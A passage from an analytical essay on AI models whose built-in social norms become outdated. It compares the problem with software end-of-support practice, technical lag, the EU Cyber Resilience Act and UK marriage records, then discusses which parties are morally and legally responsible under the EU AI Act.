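This freedom also covers choices many people would object to. The Gemma licence prohibits sexual chatbots, but the two standard licences that most often replace it don't. Castaño and colleagues found that explicit content was one of the five main topics in the descriptions of models on Hugging Face. People who make such models have rejected the developer's norms rather than followed outdated ones, and a newer official version wouldn't change their minds.

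Few users are likely to retrain a model just to change its norms, though. Retraining requires suitable examples, some technical skill and, above all, someone who has noticed the problem. Descendants also tend to cover fewer languages than their base models and to drift towards English, according to Laufer and colleagues, so a community that uses another language may find fewer corrected versions. Corrections also become outdated. If the volunteer fine-tunes her model in 2026 and then leaves the advice office, her colleagues may still be using it in 2031, with the norms that local tenants approved five years earlier.

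## What software support practices offer as a precedent

Ordinary software also stays in use for years, and its makers have long supported old versions. They announce when support will end, sell extended support to customers who need it, and deliberately keep some versions almost unchanged. AI developers' notice periods resemble these practices, but software makers designed the practices to deal with faults and security flaws, not outdated norms.

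### How support for Windows 10 ended

A product's end of life, or end of support, is the date its maker stops repairing it. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and ended ordinary support on October 14, 2025. Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025* explains that computers running it still work, but the company no longer provides technical help or the usual updates. A hosted AI model, by contrast, stops working when its developer retires it.

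Windows 10 users who aren't ready to switch can get updates that fix serious security holes and change nothing else. The terms below come from Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* and, for businesses, its *Cost and coverage*.

| Stage | Ends | What the owner gets | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support | October 14, 2025 | Security updates, other fixes, new features and technical help | Included |
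| Extended updates for consumers | October 12, 2027 | Critical and important security updates | Free for those who sync their settings, otherwise 1,000 reward points or $30 |
| Extended updates for businesses | After three years at most | Critical and important security updates | $61 per device in the first year, doubling each year |

A business that buys all three extra years of Windows 10 security updates for a computer pays $61, then $122, then $244, or $427 in total. The rising price gives it a stronger reason each year to leave Windows 10, without forcing it to. Consumers were originally offered only one extra year, but Microsoft later added another.

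A long-term support release is a software version that its maker promises to maintain for longer than usual while changing as little as possible. It suits equipment that is expensive to retest, such as cash machines and hospital scanners. Microsoft's long-term edition of Windows 10 for specialised devices came out in 2021 and has support until January 2032.

Many people stayed on Windows 10 after ordinary support ended. In November 2025, the following month, it still ran on 42.7% of Windows desktops worldwide, according to figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter in TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*. By October 2026 the share was 25.2%, as WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026) reports. If the share had fallen at a steady rate between those two months, the time it took to halve would be

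$$h = \frac{11 \ln 2}{\ln(42.7/25.2)} \approx 14.5 \text{ months}$$

On the OpenRouter marketplace, a leading AI model typically lost half its revenue share in about ten weeks. This is only loosely comparable to the figure for operating systems, which counts computers rather than money. But switching models on OpenRouter means changing a line of text, while switching operating systems can mean buying a computer, because some people's hardware doesn't meet the requirements for Windows 11.

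The StatCounter figures are approximate because they come from a limited sample of websites, and they sometimes jump. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reports that Windows 10's German share fell by 5.5 points in September 2026, to 19.5%. That would mean more than a fifth of Germany's remaining Windows 10 computers had disappeared in a month, after a long period with little change. The figures also don't show how many remaining owners signed up for extended updates. Even so, they suggest that a large group stayed on Windows 10. Windows 7, which lost ordinary support in January 2020, still had a 0.43% share in October 2026.

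Microsoft gave years of notice, offered a free upgrade for computers that could run it, and warned people about viruses. The maker of a device with an outdated language model could give only a much weaker warning, so an end date alone would probably persuade even fewer owners to replace the device.

### Technical lag

Software engineers have a measure for how far behind an installed version is. Technical lag is the gap between the version of a software package in use and the newest one its makers offer, a definition that *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) credits to work by Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues from 2017. *MALTA* (2026) gives a more general form. It compares the current state $c$ with a "gold standard" $g$, using a lag function $\ell$:

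$$\text{lag}(t) = \ell\big(g(t),\, c\big)$$

Time lag is the time between the release of the version in use and the release of the newest version. Version lag is the number of newer releases. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 3 in March 2024 and its recommended successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025. A business still using Claude Haiku 3 when Anthropic retired it in April 2026 had a time lag of 19 months. Its version lag within the Haiku line was two, because Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both come out since.

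Lag is common even where updating is easy. *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (2018) examined npm, a large public collection of JavaScript packages that programmers build into their own software. From 2015 onwards, releases that had any lag were seven to nine months behind on average. A quarter of them were more than nine months behind, and another quarter were less than 52 days behind.

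Panter and Eisty (2026), in *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt*, reviewed 18 studies and found several causes of delayed updates that also keep businesses on old AI models. Programmers tie their code to a specific version, they fear that an update will break something, and testing is expensive. Software also inherits lag from the software it is built on. In Docker, a system for packaging software with everything it needs to run, nearly 70% of popular packages built on another package used an outdated version of it, with a median lag of 5.6 months. AI models derived from old open-weight models start out dated in much the same way.

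Some lag can be sensible, though. Panter and Eisty cite XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. In March 2024 a programmer discovered that someone had hidden a back door in its latest versions, so the people exposed were those who had updated fastest. Among Linux systems, Arch Linux aims for the newest packages, while CentOS traditionally accepted more lag for stability. A customer who waits a few months before adopting a new model may be making a similarly sensible choice.

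Technical lag is seriously limited as a measure of outdated norms because it compares a version only with other versions. If a developer abandons a family of models, the last one has no lag, however old it gets. A new release adds to the lag of every older model, even if no norm has changed. In principle, researchers could replace $g$ with the latest survey of a norm, and the lag would then be the normative gap. However, somebody would have to pay for the survey and decide whom to ask, whereas a program can look up the newest release in a second.

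### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a support period for most connected hardware and software sold there. Under *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), the period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, so a washing machine that people keep for 11 years should get about 11 years of support. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, in which case it needs support only for that time. The Act's preamble gives the example of a contact-tracing app that people need only during a pandemic. It also names products that should get more than five years, including routers and operating systems.

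Manufacturers must state the month and year when support ends at the time of purchase, and notify owners when that date arrives if the product can display a message. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. In the United States, few of the product pages that FTC staff checked said when support would end.

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin on December 11, 2027, and *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* is a guide for companies preparing for them. Products already on the market by then are exempt from most of these duties unless their makers substantially modify them. The AI Act treats older high-risk systems similarly. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own security rules, and open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. It probably excludes many open-weight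 models too, although it defines open-source software by its source code and doesn't mention weights.

The more important limit for outdated norms is that support under the Act covers only security. A manufacturer has to deal with vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, but not with a language model's outdated norms.

Two of the Act's provisions could indirectly affect whether owners have to change models. According to the preamble, manufacturers should supply security updates separately from new functions where they can, so that nobody has to accept a redesign to stay safe. A new language model would probably count as a new function, so an owner could refuse it and still get the fixes. But a manufacturer is also allowed to fix vulnerabilities only in its latest version, if owners of older versions can move to it without paying for the software or new equipment. If the latest version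 contains a newer model, those owners would have to accept its norms to get the fixes.

The preamble also suggests that manufacturers consider releasing a product's source code when support ends, so that others can keep repairing it. For a device with a language model, the equivalent would be to release the weights and the tools for replacing them. Some owners could then install a newer model, although the old one would also become easier to copy.

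### Marriage records in England and Wales

Marriage record systems are a closer precedent for outdated norms than security fixes, which correct mistakes. These systems worked as their designers intended until people's idea of marriage changed.

The Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Act became law in England and Wales in July 2013. Systems that had one field for a husband and one for a wife, or that rejected two spouses of the same sex, couldn't record the new marriages correctly. The first weddings took place on March 29, 2014, a little over eight months later. Couples who wanted to convert a civil partnership into a marriage had to wait until December 10, almost 17 months after the Act became law. That time also went on regulations, new forms and staff training, so the dates don't show how long the programming took. Taxpayers and people who pay registration fees covered the cost of changing the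 public registration systems, while employers, insurers and pension schemes had to pay for changes to their own.

Under one schedule of the Act, references to marriage in existing legislation include the marriage of a same-sex couple, so Parliament didn't have to rewrite every older law. Conventional software can't follow a general instruction like that, so programmers have to find and change each field. A language model can sometimes follow one, although written instructions have had mixed results against bias.

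Another change to the same records took much longer. From 1837, marriage entries in England and Wales gave the names and occupations of the couple's fathers but not of their mothers. In August 2014 David Cameron, then prime minister, promised to change this. Entries have included mothers' names since May 4, 2021, when an electronic register replaced the paper books, again at public expense. Much of the delay was in Parliament, where several bills failed before one passed in 2019.

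By then, hardly anyone still defended the old marriage entries, but registrars could keep filling them in, and no wedding had to wait for a correction. The systems for same-sex marriage had to change by a fixed day, because without the change people could not exercise a new legal right. A language model with an outdated norm is usually closer to the first case, since it keeps producing letters that look complete.

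### Where the comparison with security breaks down

The XZ Utils back door shows how widely people can agree about a security problem. Within days it had a reference number, CVE-2024-3094, and the maximum severity score of 10. Engineers anywhere could check whether they had an affected version and remove the danger by returning to an earlier one.

An outdated norm has no such reference number, because people must first agree that it is outdated. Parliament settled that question for marriage records, and an expert task force largely settled it for the kidney equation. No comparable body can rule on whether a letter should mention that a tenant works from home. A developer could ask a panel or commission a survey, but people who disagreed with the result would have no particular reason to accept it.

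The right answer to a question about social norms also varies between communities. People with different norms face the same danger from a software back door, so they can install the same fix. When groups' views are diverging, as Americans' are on same-sex marriage, an update that brings a model closer to one group can move it further from another. Many people may want to refuse an update to a model's norms for good reasons, whereas few want to keep a security hole. Even for security updates, the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble says that users should be able to turn off automatic updates.

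Severity is harder to score as well. The usual security scores combine factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and what the attacker could then do. A reviewer could consider how many people an outdated norm affects and whether it changes a decision about them, such as who gets an interview. These criteria would sensibly rate an outdated norm as more severe in a hiring system than in a recipe assistant. But they wouldn't determine whether an insulting phrase in a thousand letters is worse than one lost interview, and people who disagree about the norm will often disagree about that too.

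A software patch often changes a few lines that programmers can read, whereas retraining a model changes many weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights what else will be different. This difference is easy to exaggerate, though. Ordinary patches also break things, which is why so many programmers put them off, and an adapter or a written instruction can be a fairly small change to a model.

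Panter and Eisty compare technical lag to a debt that gathers interest, since a late update tends to need more rewriting and retesting than an early one. Moving from a retired AI model to its successor usually takes only a few edits, so delay adds little programming work. But a business that skips three versions gets all their changes in norms at once, and will find it harder to tell which changes its users object to.

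Outdated norms are easier to manage than security flaws in that developers have more time to respond. Attackers may exploit a known flaw within hours, so software makers have to work quickly and often in secret. Most norms move by a point or two a year, so developers can publish a proposed change, collect objections and test the result, which security engineers can rarely do.

### What AI developers could borrow

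The simplest practice to copy is a visible date. Every model, including one inside an appliance, could come with its knowledge cutoff, as software comes with a version number. Many hosted models already come with a published cutoff. The strongest objection is that a single date can give false confidence, because much of the training text may be years older, as it was for the RedPajama models. A developer could address this by publishing how much of the training text comes from each year, and also when people wrote the examples and judgments used in post-training. Even a rough breakdown would be more informative than the cutoff alone.

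A support end date could work as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act, with a month and year that buyers see before they pay. The maker would have to state separately how long it will fix security flaws and how long it will supply newer models, or buyers would assume that one promise covers both. The end date would be a poor guide to when a model's norms become outdated, because norms change at different speeds. British opinion on birth certificates shifted sharply in less than the Act's five-year minimum support period, while many other attitudes barely move in a decade. But buyers would at least know, for example, that a device with a ten-year life will get new models for only two years.

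Scheduled reviews would deal with that problem more directly. Once a year, a developer or a large customer could give the model a fixed set of questions and writing tasks, compare its answers with new surveys, and ask some of the people affected to read a sample. A tenants' association could do a small version in an afternoon with twenty letters and a few tenants. However, whoever chooses the questions decides which norms get attention, and whoever writes the verdict could present a preference as the community's view. Publishing the questions, the answers and the reviewers' disagreements would reduce this risk but not remove it. Keeping the review separate from the decision to update would also let a reviewer report that opinion has moved without recommending that the model follow it.

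The most ambitious idea is a long-term version of a model that keeps its output format and general behaviour for, say, five years while the developer updates a short list of norms. Customers who pin a version to protect their templates might well pay for this, perhaps at a price that rises each year like Microsoft's. But the same weights produce both the format and the norms, so customers would have to retest after every update, which they chose a long-term version to avoid.

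A developer could partly solve the problem by leaving the base weights unchanged and supplying each norm update as a separate adapter or written instruction, with a list of the outputs it is meant to change. Customers could compare letters with and without the update, and remove it if they preferred the old ones. Someone would still have to test each update on every long-term model, and several updates might interfere with one another. Extended support that copied Windows 10's security-only terms would be much cheaper to provide, but it would keep the old norms in use longer.

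## Who ought to answer for outdated norms

Dated labels, yearly reviews and separate norm updates all take time and money, which somebody has to provide. Who ought to provide them is a moral question, and it could be fair to expect some organisations to do more than the law requires.

### The parties behind one letter

Suppose a tenant loses a flat because a housing-advice assistant wrote a letter for her that half apologised for her working from home. Depending on the form of the assistant, any of several parties may have contributed to that letter.

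| Party | What it does | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the original model | The company whose model writes the letters |
| Maker of a descendant | Fine-tunes, compresses or merges an existing model | The hobbyist who compressed a charity's version |
| Hosting platform | Distributes models that others made | Hugging Face |
| Integrator | Builds a model into a service for a customer | A software firm that set up the assistant |
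| Deployer | Puts the assistant to use | The tenants' association or the advice office |
| Device maker | Sells a product with a model inside | The manufacturer of the home device |
| User | Asks for the letter | The tenant |

One person can have several of these roles. The volunteer who downloads a model, fine-tunes it and writes letters with it is both the maker of a descendant model and a user, and she also makes most of the deployer's decisions.

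Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. An organisation that uses a model knows its own purposes but may never hear about faults that others found earlier. Reed and colleagues conclude that the parties should share responsibility, with the organisation using the AI remaining primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI models to such organisations, funded the research, but the proposal would also make suppliers responsible for the risks they create.

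Each party can also explain why the problem belongs to someone else. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, and many saw the questions in ethical guidelines as outside their power or responsibility. They believed some of this work was a job for the previous or next person in the chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find whoever could repair the harm. In the tenant's case, the developer can say that its model matched opinion when it came out, the integrator can say that it chose a reputable model, and the association can say that nobody had complained, and all three statements may be true.

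### The problem of many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, introduced it to describe governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether that person has a good excuse.

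Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their actions or omissions caused it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. How easily we can name someone responsible depends on how we describe the outcome. It is hard if the complaint is that society changed and the model didn't, but fairly easy if the complaint is that nobody at the association read any letters between 2024 and 2027.

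The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to that work and applies it to machine learning. Nissenbaum also listed "bugs" as a barrier to accountability, because developers can treat them as a fact of life for which nobody is to blame. "It's just an old model" could easily become the same kind of excuse.

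Responsibility for an outdated norm is harder to trace when the norm comes from a trained model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that a model merges many people's judgments into one set of weights, so no contributor could have produced its behaviour alone. An investigator can often identify the official who signed a document, but probably couldn't identify the web pages or raters that led a model to apologise for home working.

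*No One to Blame* (2026) describes organisations in which so many roles share responsibility that nobody has to answer for a bad outcome. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that developers, institutions and users can share responsibility without diluting it. These claims are compatible because the first is about how organisations behave and the second is about their obligations. Moral responsibility also doesn't have to add up to 100%. If the developer and the association could each have corrected the letter alone, neither is partly excused by the other's failure to do so.

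### Blame and the duty to prevent harm

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young discusses clothes made in sweatshops. A retailer may buy them through an importer, an exporter and a contractor, who divides the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Under what Young calls the liability model, one looks for someone whose voluntary and informed act caused the harm, and blames that person or demands compensation. Young would apply this model to factory managers who break labour law.

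The liability model hardly applies to retailers and shoppers, so Young adds a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they aren't at fault. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

Outdated norms fit this second model well in some ways. People are normally blamed for departing from acceptable conduct, but an outdated letter may follow what most people considered acceptable when the training text was written. Compensating one tenant would also leave the next tenant's letter unchanged. The parties depend on one another, because the association can't retrain a hosted model and the developer doesn't see how landlords react to the letters.

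However, Young's account is far from a complete fit. Young was writing about structural injustice, which puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation. A hiring model that many employers use and that marks down everyone with a career break might qualify, but an awkward sentence in a letter falls well short. A duty to prevent lesser harms needs a more ordinary justification, for example that prevention would take very little effort.

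*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the social connection model plays down real culpability, such as that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Applying the model to outdated norms in AI could do the same. An association that ignored three complaints about its letters, for example, deserves blame as well as an invitation to cooperate.

*The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, explains that failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility can itself be a wrong that later justifies blame. If the association has promised to review its letters every year and doesn't, the tenant can blame it for the missed review, even though nobody could have predicted which norm would change.

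### An argument from foresight, power and benefit

Parties that share a responsibility don't necessarily have equal shares of it. In a longer version of the same essay, Young (2006) proposes four considerations: a party's power over the process, its privilege within it, its interest in changing it and its ability to act with others. An argument for outdated norms can keep power, narrow privilege to the benefit a party gets from the model, and add foresight:

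1. A party is more responsible for an outdated norm the better it could foresee the change.
2. It is more responsible the more it could do about the change.
3. It is more responsible the more it benefits from continued use of the model.
4. Its share of the responsibility therefore depends on its foresight, its power to act and its benefit.

The first two premises correspond to Thompson's excuses of ignorance and compulsion. The third resembles the principle in climate ethics that those who benefit from pollution should help pay for its effects.

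**Foresight.** A developer training a model in 2019 could be sure that some norms would change, even though it could hardly have predicted that British opinion on birth certificates would move 23 points in three years. Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, because competent officials should expect common kinds of fault and take precautions. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a similar argument about injuries caused by AI agents under American negligence law, where developers may claim that the exact path to the harm was too novel to predict.

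Developers can reasonably reply that they can't foresee many of the eventual uses of a general-purpose model, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains. A developer may know that attitudes to work will change without knowing that a tenants' association will use its model to describe tenants' jobs. This excuses the developer from anticipating that use, but not from telling customers how old the model's sources are.

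Under the foresight premise, the developer bears more responsibility at first and the deployer bears more later, in all three forms of the assistant. On release day, the developer knows most about the model's age, and nobody knows which norms will change. Five years later, anyone at the association who talks to tenants and landlords can see what has changed. With the home device, though, the owner may be the only person who ever reads the letters, and may have no way to report a problem to the manufacturer.

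Ignorance isn't always a good excuse, and what looks like ignorance is sometimes disagreement. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* separates people who see no duty to act because they don't know the climate is changing from people who know the facts and still see no duty. An association might not know that landlords have stopped minding home working, or it might know and still think it good manners to apologise for it. More information would help only in the first case. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse when finding out would have been easy, as when a few tenants could have read twenty letters in an afternoon.

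The three forms differ most clearly on the premise about power to act. The association can at least switch to another hosted model, the owner of a home device depends on the manufacturer, and the volunteer can change her copy herself.

But a party can give up its power on purpose. A manufacturer might save two euros per device by leaving out the means to update the model, and years later truthfully say that it cannot correct the letters. If only present power counted, the manufacturer's own decision to save money would excuse it. The premise works only if it also covers the power a party had when it made the decisions that now limit it.

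The total time required also matters. Suppose 1,000 associations use the same hosted model, and each would need four hours to check it for outdated norms, for a total of 4,000 hours. If the developer could do the part common to all of them in 400 hours, leaving each association one hour of work on local questions, the total would fall to 1,400 hours. This is a reason to give the common part to the developer, even though every association could do it alone.

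Benefit is the weakest of the three premises. The developer of a hosted model earns money from every letter, which seems a fair reason to expect something in return. But the manufacturer of the home device was paid at the sale and may earn nothing from the device's tenth year of use. The developer of the open-weight model may earn nothing from the volunteer's copy. The person who benefits most from a free letter is often the tenant, and it would be perverse to hold her responsible for its outdated norms because she benefits from it.

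Climate ethicists have a similar dispute over whether the costs of damage should fall on those who caused it (the "polluter pays" principle) or those who gained from it (the "beneficiary pays" principle). *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* calls the move from the first principle to the second "unjustified" in its full title. For outdated norms, benefit seems more useful for deciding who should pay for a correction than who should have made it. A charity that gains nothing from its assistant still shouldn't send letters that harm its clients, but it has a good claim to help with the cost of the correction.

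With the premises adjusted in this way, the answer differs between the three forms.

| Form of the assistant | Main responsibility for correcting the norm | What others still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The association for its letters, the developer for faults that affect all customers | The integrator should pass information between them |
| Home device | The manufacturer, including for how long it chose to supply new models | The owner can install updates and report problems |
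| Open-weight model | The advice office, with the volunteer doing the work | The developer and the makers of descendants should have stated the model's age |

### The case for each party

The most common reason for holding developers responsible is that they chose the training data and the judgments used in post-training. Those choices explain only the gap that existed at the training cutoff. In the invented example where the model was 25 points from current opinion, that gap was 5 points, and the other 20 came from later change. Holding the developer responsible for those 20 points requires a different argument, such as that it kept selling a model only it could retrain. That argument doesn't apply to a downloaded model, which others can retrain. Developers also have a special reason for care because, as *The Conscience Fallacy* notes, a flaw in the weights reaches every deployment unless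 someone downstream catches it.

Deployers know the setting, and they decide each month whether to keep the system. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* holds that an institution is responsible if it lets a model's output into important work with no way to check it. This seems right for a tenants' association that sends hundreds of letters. But deployers are often small, and the person operating the system can be blamed for what is mainly the fault of others. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and the system's reputation is protected. If the association dismissed the volunteer who sent the letter, it would be treating her as a moral crumple zone.

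Integrators are easy to overlook, but a small association may rely on one for every technical decision. The integrator is the software firm that picked the model, pinned its version and wrote its standing instructions. If the association still pays the firm a monthly fee, the firm is probably in the best position to notice that the model is three years old. If the firm delivered the assistant and left, its main duty was to warn the association that the model would become outdated and to say who would need to check it.

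People who make new models from existing ones have a narrower duty. Someone who only compresses a model hasn't chosen its norms and can't be expected to study them. But a new upload date makes an old model look recent. Only the uploader can easily prevent this, by stating which model the new one came from and how old that model's training text is.

Hosting platforms should act because they can warn many people at once. Some evidence suggests that pressure from a platform works. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in a project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. After GitHub placed the project behind a login page, the project's leaders removed pornographic images from discussions and adopted a code of conduct, partly to get the restriction lifted.

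This is only one project, and its leaders complained that a rival with links to a pornography site hadn't faced the same treatment. Deepfake pornography also damages a project's reputation in a way that a slightly dated letter doesn't. A platform could reasonably require a cutoff date on every model page, but it has no special knowledge of what tenants and landlords now expect, so it shouldn't have to judge the norms.

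Because the volunteer runs her own copy, she has duties that a tenant using the association's website doesn't. These duties should still be modest, because she is unpaid and has little time. She can reasonably be expected to read what she sends and act on complaints, but not to follow attitude surveys.

### Whether open release passes on the duty

Some open-source developers believe that responsibility passes to users along with the software. Members of a deepfake project told Widder and colleagues that free software gives everyone the right to use it for any purpose, so its makers can't control how people use it. They also argued that tools are neutral, and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. If their project stopped, they said, people would use another.

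Researchers have long been divided on who should be responsible. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that about half of researchers in language technology thought developers should be ethically responsible for misuse of a system after its public release. It is harder to hold developers responsible for misuse than for outdated norms, because a criminal comes between the developer and the harm. The volunteer isn't misusing the model when she asks for a letter, and the outdated norm comes from the model itself.

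For the same reason, the comparison with paint is weak. A language model, unlike paint, has a default for almost everything a user leaves unsaid, including how tenants should describe their jobs. Widder and colleagues place harms on a scale from those caused by how software was built to those caused by how people use it. They found that open source deals better with the first kind, since anyone can inspect the code. Outdated norms are closer to the first kind, but inspection helps less with them because nobody can read a norm directly from the weights.

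The point about control is stronger, because a developer has no duty to recall files that it can't recall, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that a release can't be undone. But this makes the decisions before release more important. The developer can foresee that some people will run the model for years without checking it, and before release it can still publish the dates of its training text, supply a set of test questions and explain how to fine-tune the model. If it does none of this, it is partly responsible for the neglect that follows. Even if someone else would have released a similar model, that doesn't excuse the developer for leaving out the dates.

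This remaining responsibility should shrink with time. After five years and three generations of descendant models, the volunteer's decisions affect her letters much more than the original release does. A heavier duty could also discourage developers from releasing weights at all, which would leave communities less free to choose their own norms.

### Who may decide which norm is current

A more basic objection is that none of these parties has the authority to say which norm is current. Neither a company that trains models nor a tenants' association was elected. If updating a norm means imposing one side's view on the other, perhaps nobody has a duty to do it.

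According to Stack Overflow's *can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes software licence terms that forbid particular uses, even torture. It doubts that anyone could enforce such terms. It also argues that some developers would ban use in meat production and others would ban use in war, making it practically impossible to comply with everyone's terms. People who build on several models would have the same difficulty if every developer and every maker of a descendant model enforced its own idea of current norms.

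The objection is weaker than it appears, because nobody had special authority to put the old norm into the model either. Most of the duties discussed so far don't require such authority. A developer can state a model's age, an integrator can pass on a complaint, and an association can find out what tenants think, all without deciding who is right. The objection applies fully only to the last step, changing the output for everyone.

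Even then, limited authority can be enough. A letter of application is in the tenant's own voice, so she has the best claim to decide how it describes her work, while the association can decide what it says in its own name. Neither claim extends to a hiring system, where the employer and the applicants disagree about the same judgment and the applicants can't choose another system. A legislature, court or professional body could reasonably decide in such cases, although it may take years to act and may never consider most norms.

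### Disclosure, local choice and review

If nobody can settle the norm for everyone, the parties can at least make it easier for others to decide, for example through disclosure. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that information flow in both directions. Deployers need to know how a model was made, and they need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. For outdated norms, reports from deployers may matter more, since the developer can publish a date but only the association can report that landlords now find the letters odd.

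Disclosure fails when the person who receives the information can't use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which relies on downstream organisations to manage risks using information from upstream, even when that information comes too late or lacks detail. The volunteer can learn from a knowledge cutoff that her model is four years old, but not which sentences to change. The tenant may never see the notice, and someone who buys the home device second-hand probably won't either. Disclosure can also let a developer appear open while shifting the work to people with less time and skill.

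Local choice goes further by letting each community set its own norms through instructions, settings or fine-tuning. This avoids one company deciding for everyone, but it fails where the people who choose aren't the people affected. Suppose a landlords' association uses the same model to sort applications and sets it to treat home working as a sign of unstable income. However the tenants' association writes its letters, the landlords' choice will still determine who gets the flat. Local majorities can also choose norms that harm a local minority. Many users will never open the settings, so the developer's default will remain the norm for them.

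Review by affected groups tries to correct this. Young cites research on factory monitoring schemes that employers sponsored without meaningfully involving workers. These schemes were often ineffective, and some harmed the workers. Young adds that workers share responsibility for changing their conditions, partly because they know things that outsiders don't, but often need support from more powerful people. Tenants likewise know which phrases embarrass them, and shouldn't have to correct the assistant without help.

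A small panel can easily miss the people who matter most. If an outdated norm affects a share $p$ of tenants, the chance that a random panel of $k$ tenants includes none of them is

$$(1-p)^k$$

If a norm affects one tenant in ten, a randomly chosen panel of five tenants would include none of those affected 59% of the time, and a panel of twenty would include none 12% of the time. The association could invite particular groups instead, but then it has to guess in advance whom the norm affects and decide whether landlords count as an affected group. Panel members may also disagree, and the panel may change nothing if the association is free to ignore its advice.

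All three approaches need someone to start them, so the problem of many hands returns. Thompson proposes naming particular people as overseers, giving them the information and independence they need, and holding them accountable for watching over the system. Thompson criticises the official commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks for blaming a general "failure of imagination", which implies that everyone should be more imaginative but gives nobody a specific task. A statement that all parties should keep a model's norms current would have the same fault. The association could instead name one person to read a sample of correspondence with tenants every January, and the developer could name a team that must answer the resulting complaints.

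Appointing an overseer works best for a hosted model, where both organisations still exist and have a contract. A device manufacturer can appoint one too, but only while it pays for one. At the advice office, the obvious overseer is the volunteer who installed the model, and when she leaves, the office may not realise it needs another.

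## What the law requires of each party

A tenants' association can ask someone to read its AI assistant's letters every January, but in most cases no law requires it to. The European Union has detailed rules on AI systems, defective products and discrimination, but lawmakers didn't write them with outdated norms in mind. An outdated answer therefore has legal consequences only if it breaks a rule written for another reason.

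### Duties that continue after release

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4o. A tenants' association that uses a software firm's assistant is a deployer, though it may also be a provider if it commissioned the assistant and offers it under its own name.

The Act's duties start on different dates. The European Union set the last two dates in the table when it amended the Act in 2026.

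| Date | What applies | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Outright bans, and measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | All providers and deployers |
| August 2, 2025 | Documentation and a public summary of training content | Providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for breaching those model duties | The same providers |
| August 2, 2027 | The same model duties | Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 |
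| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties | Systems for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties | AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Most of the duties that continue after release concern high-risk systems. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's expected lifetime and any maintenance it needs, including software updates, but it sets no minimum for either.

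Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, to monitor how it works and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also inform people when the system helps make decisions about them.

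These duties would cover some outdated norms but not others. Take the hiring system released in January 2028 that marks down applicants with career breaks. If most of those applicants are women, the employer has reason to suspect unlawful discrimination, and should report the system and stop using it. If the system instead marks down informal cover letters, which employers have since come to accept, it may deny some good applicants an interview without threatening anyone's legal rights, and the employer can keep using it. An identical system released in November 2027 may avoid both checks because of the exemption for older systems.

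### Which uses are high-risk

The Act lists hiring systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include in this category software that checks applicants' backgrounds and flags "unexplained employment gaps".

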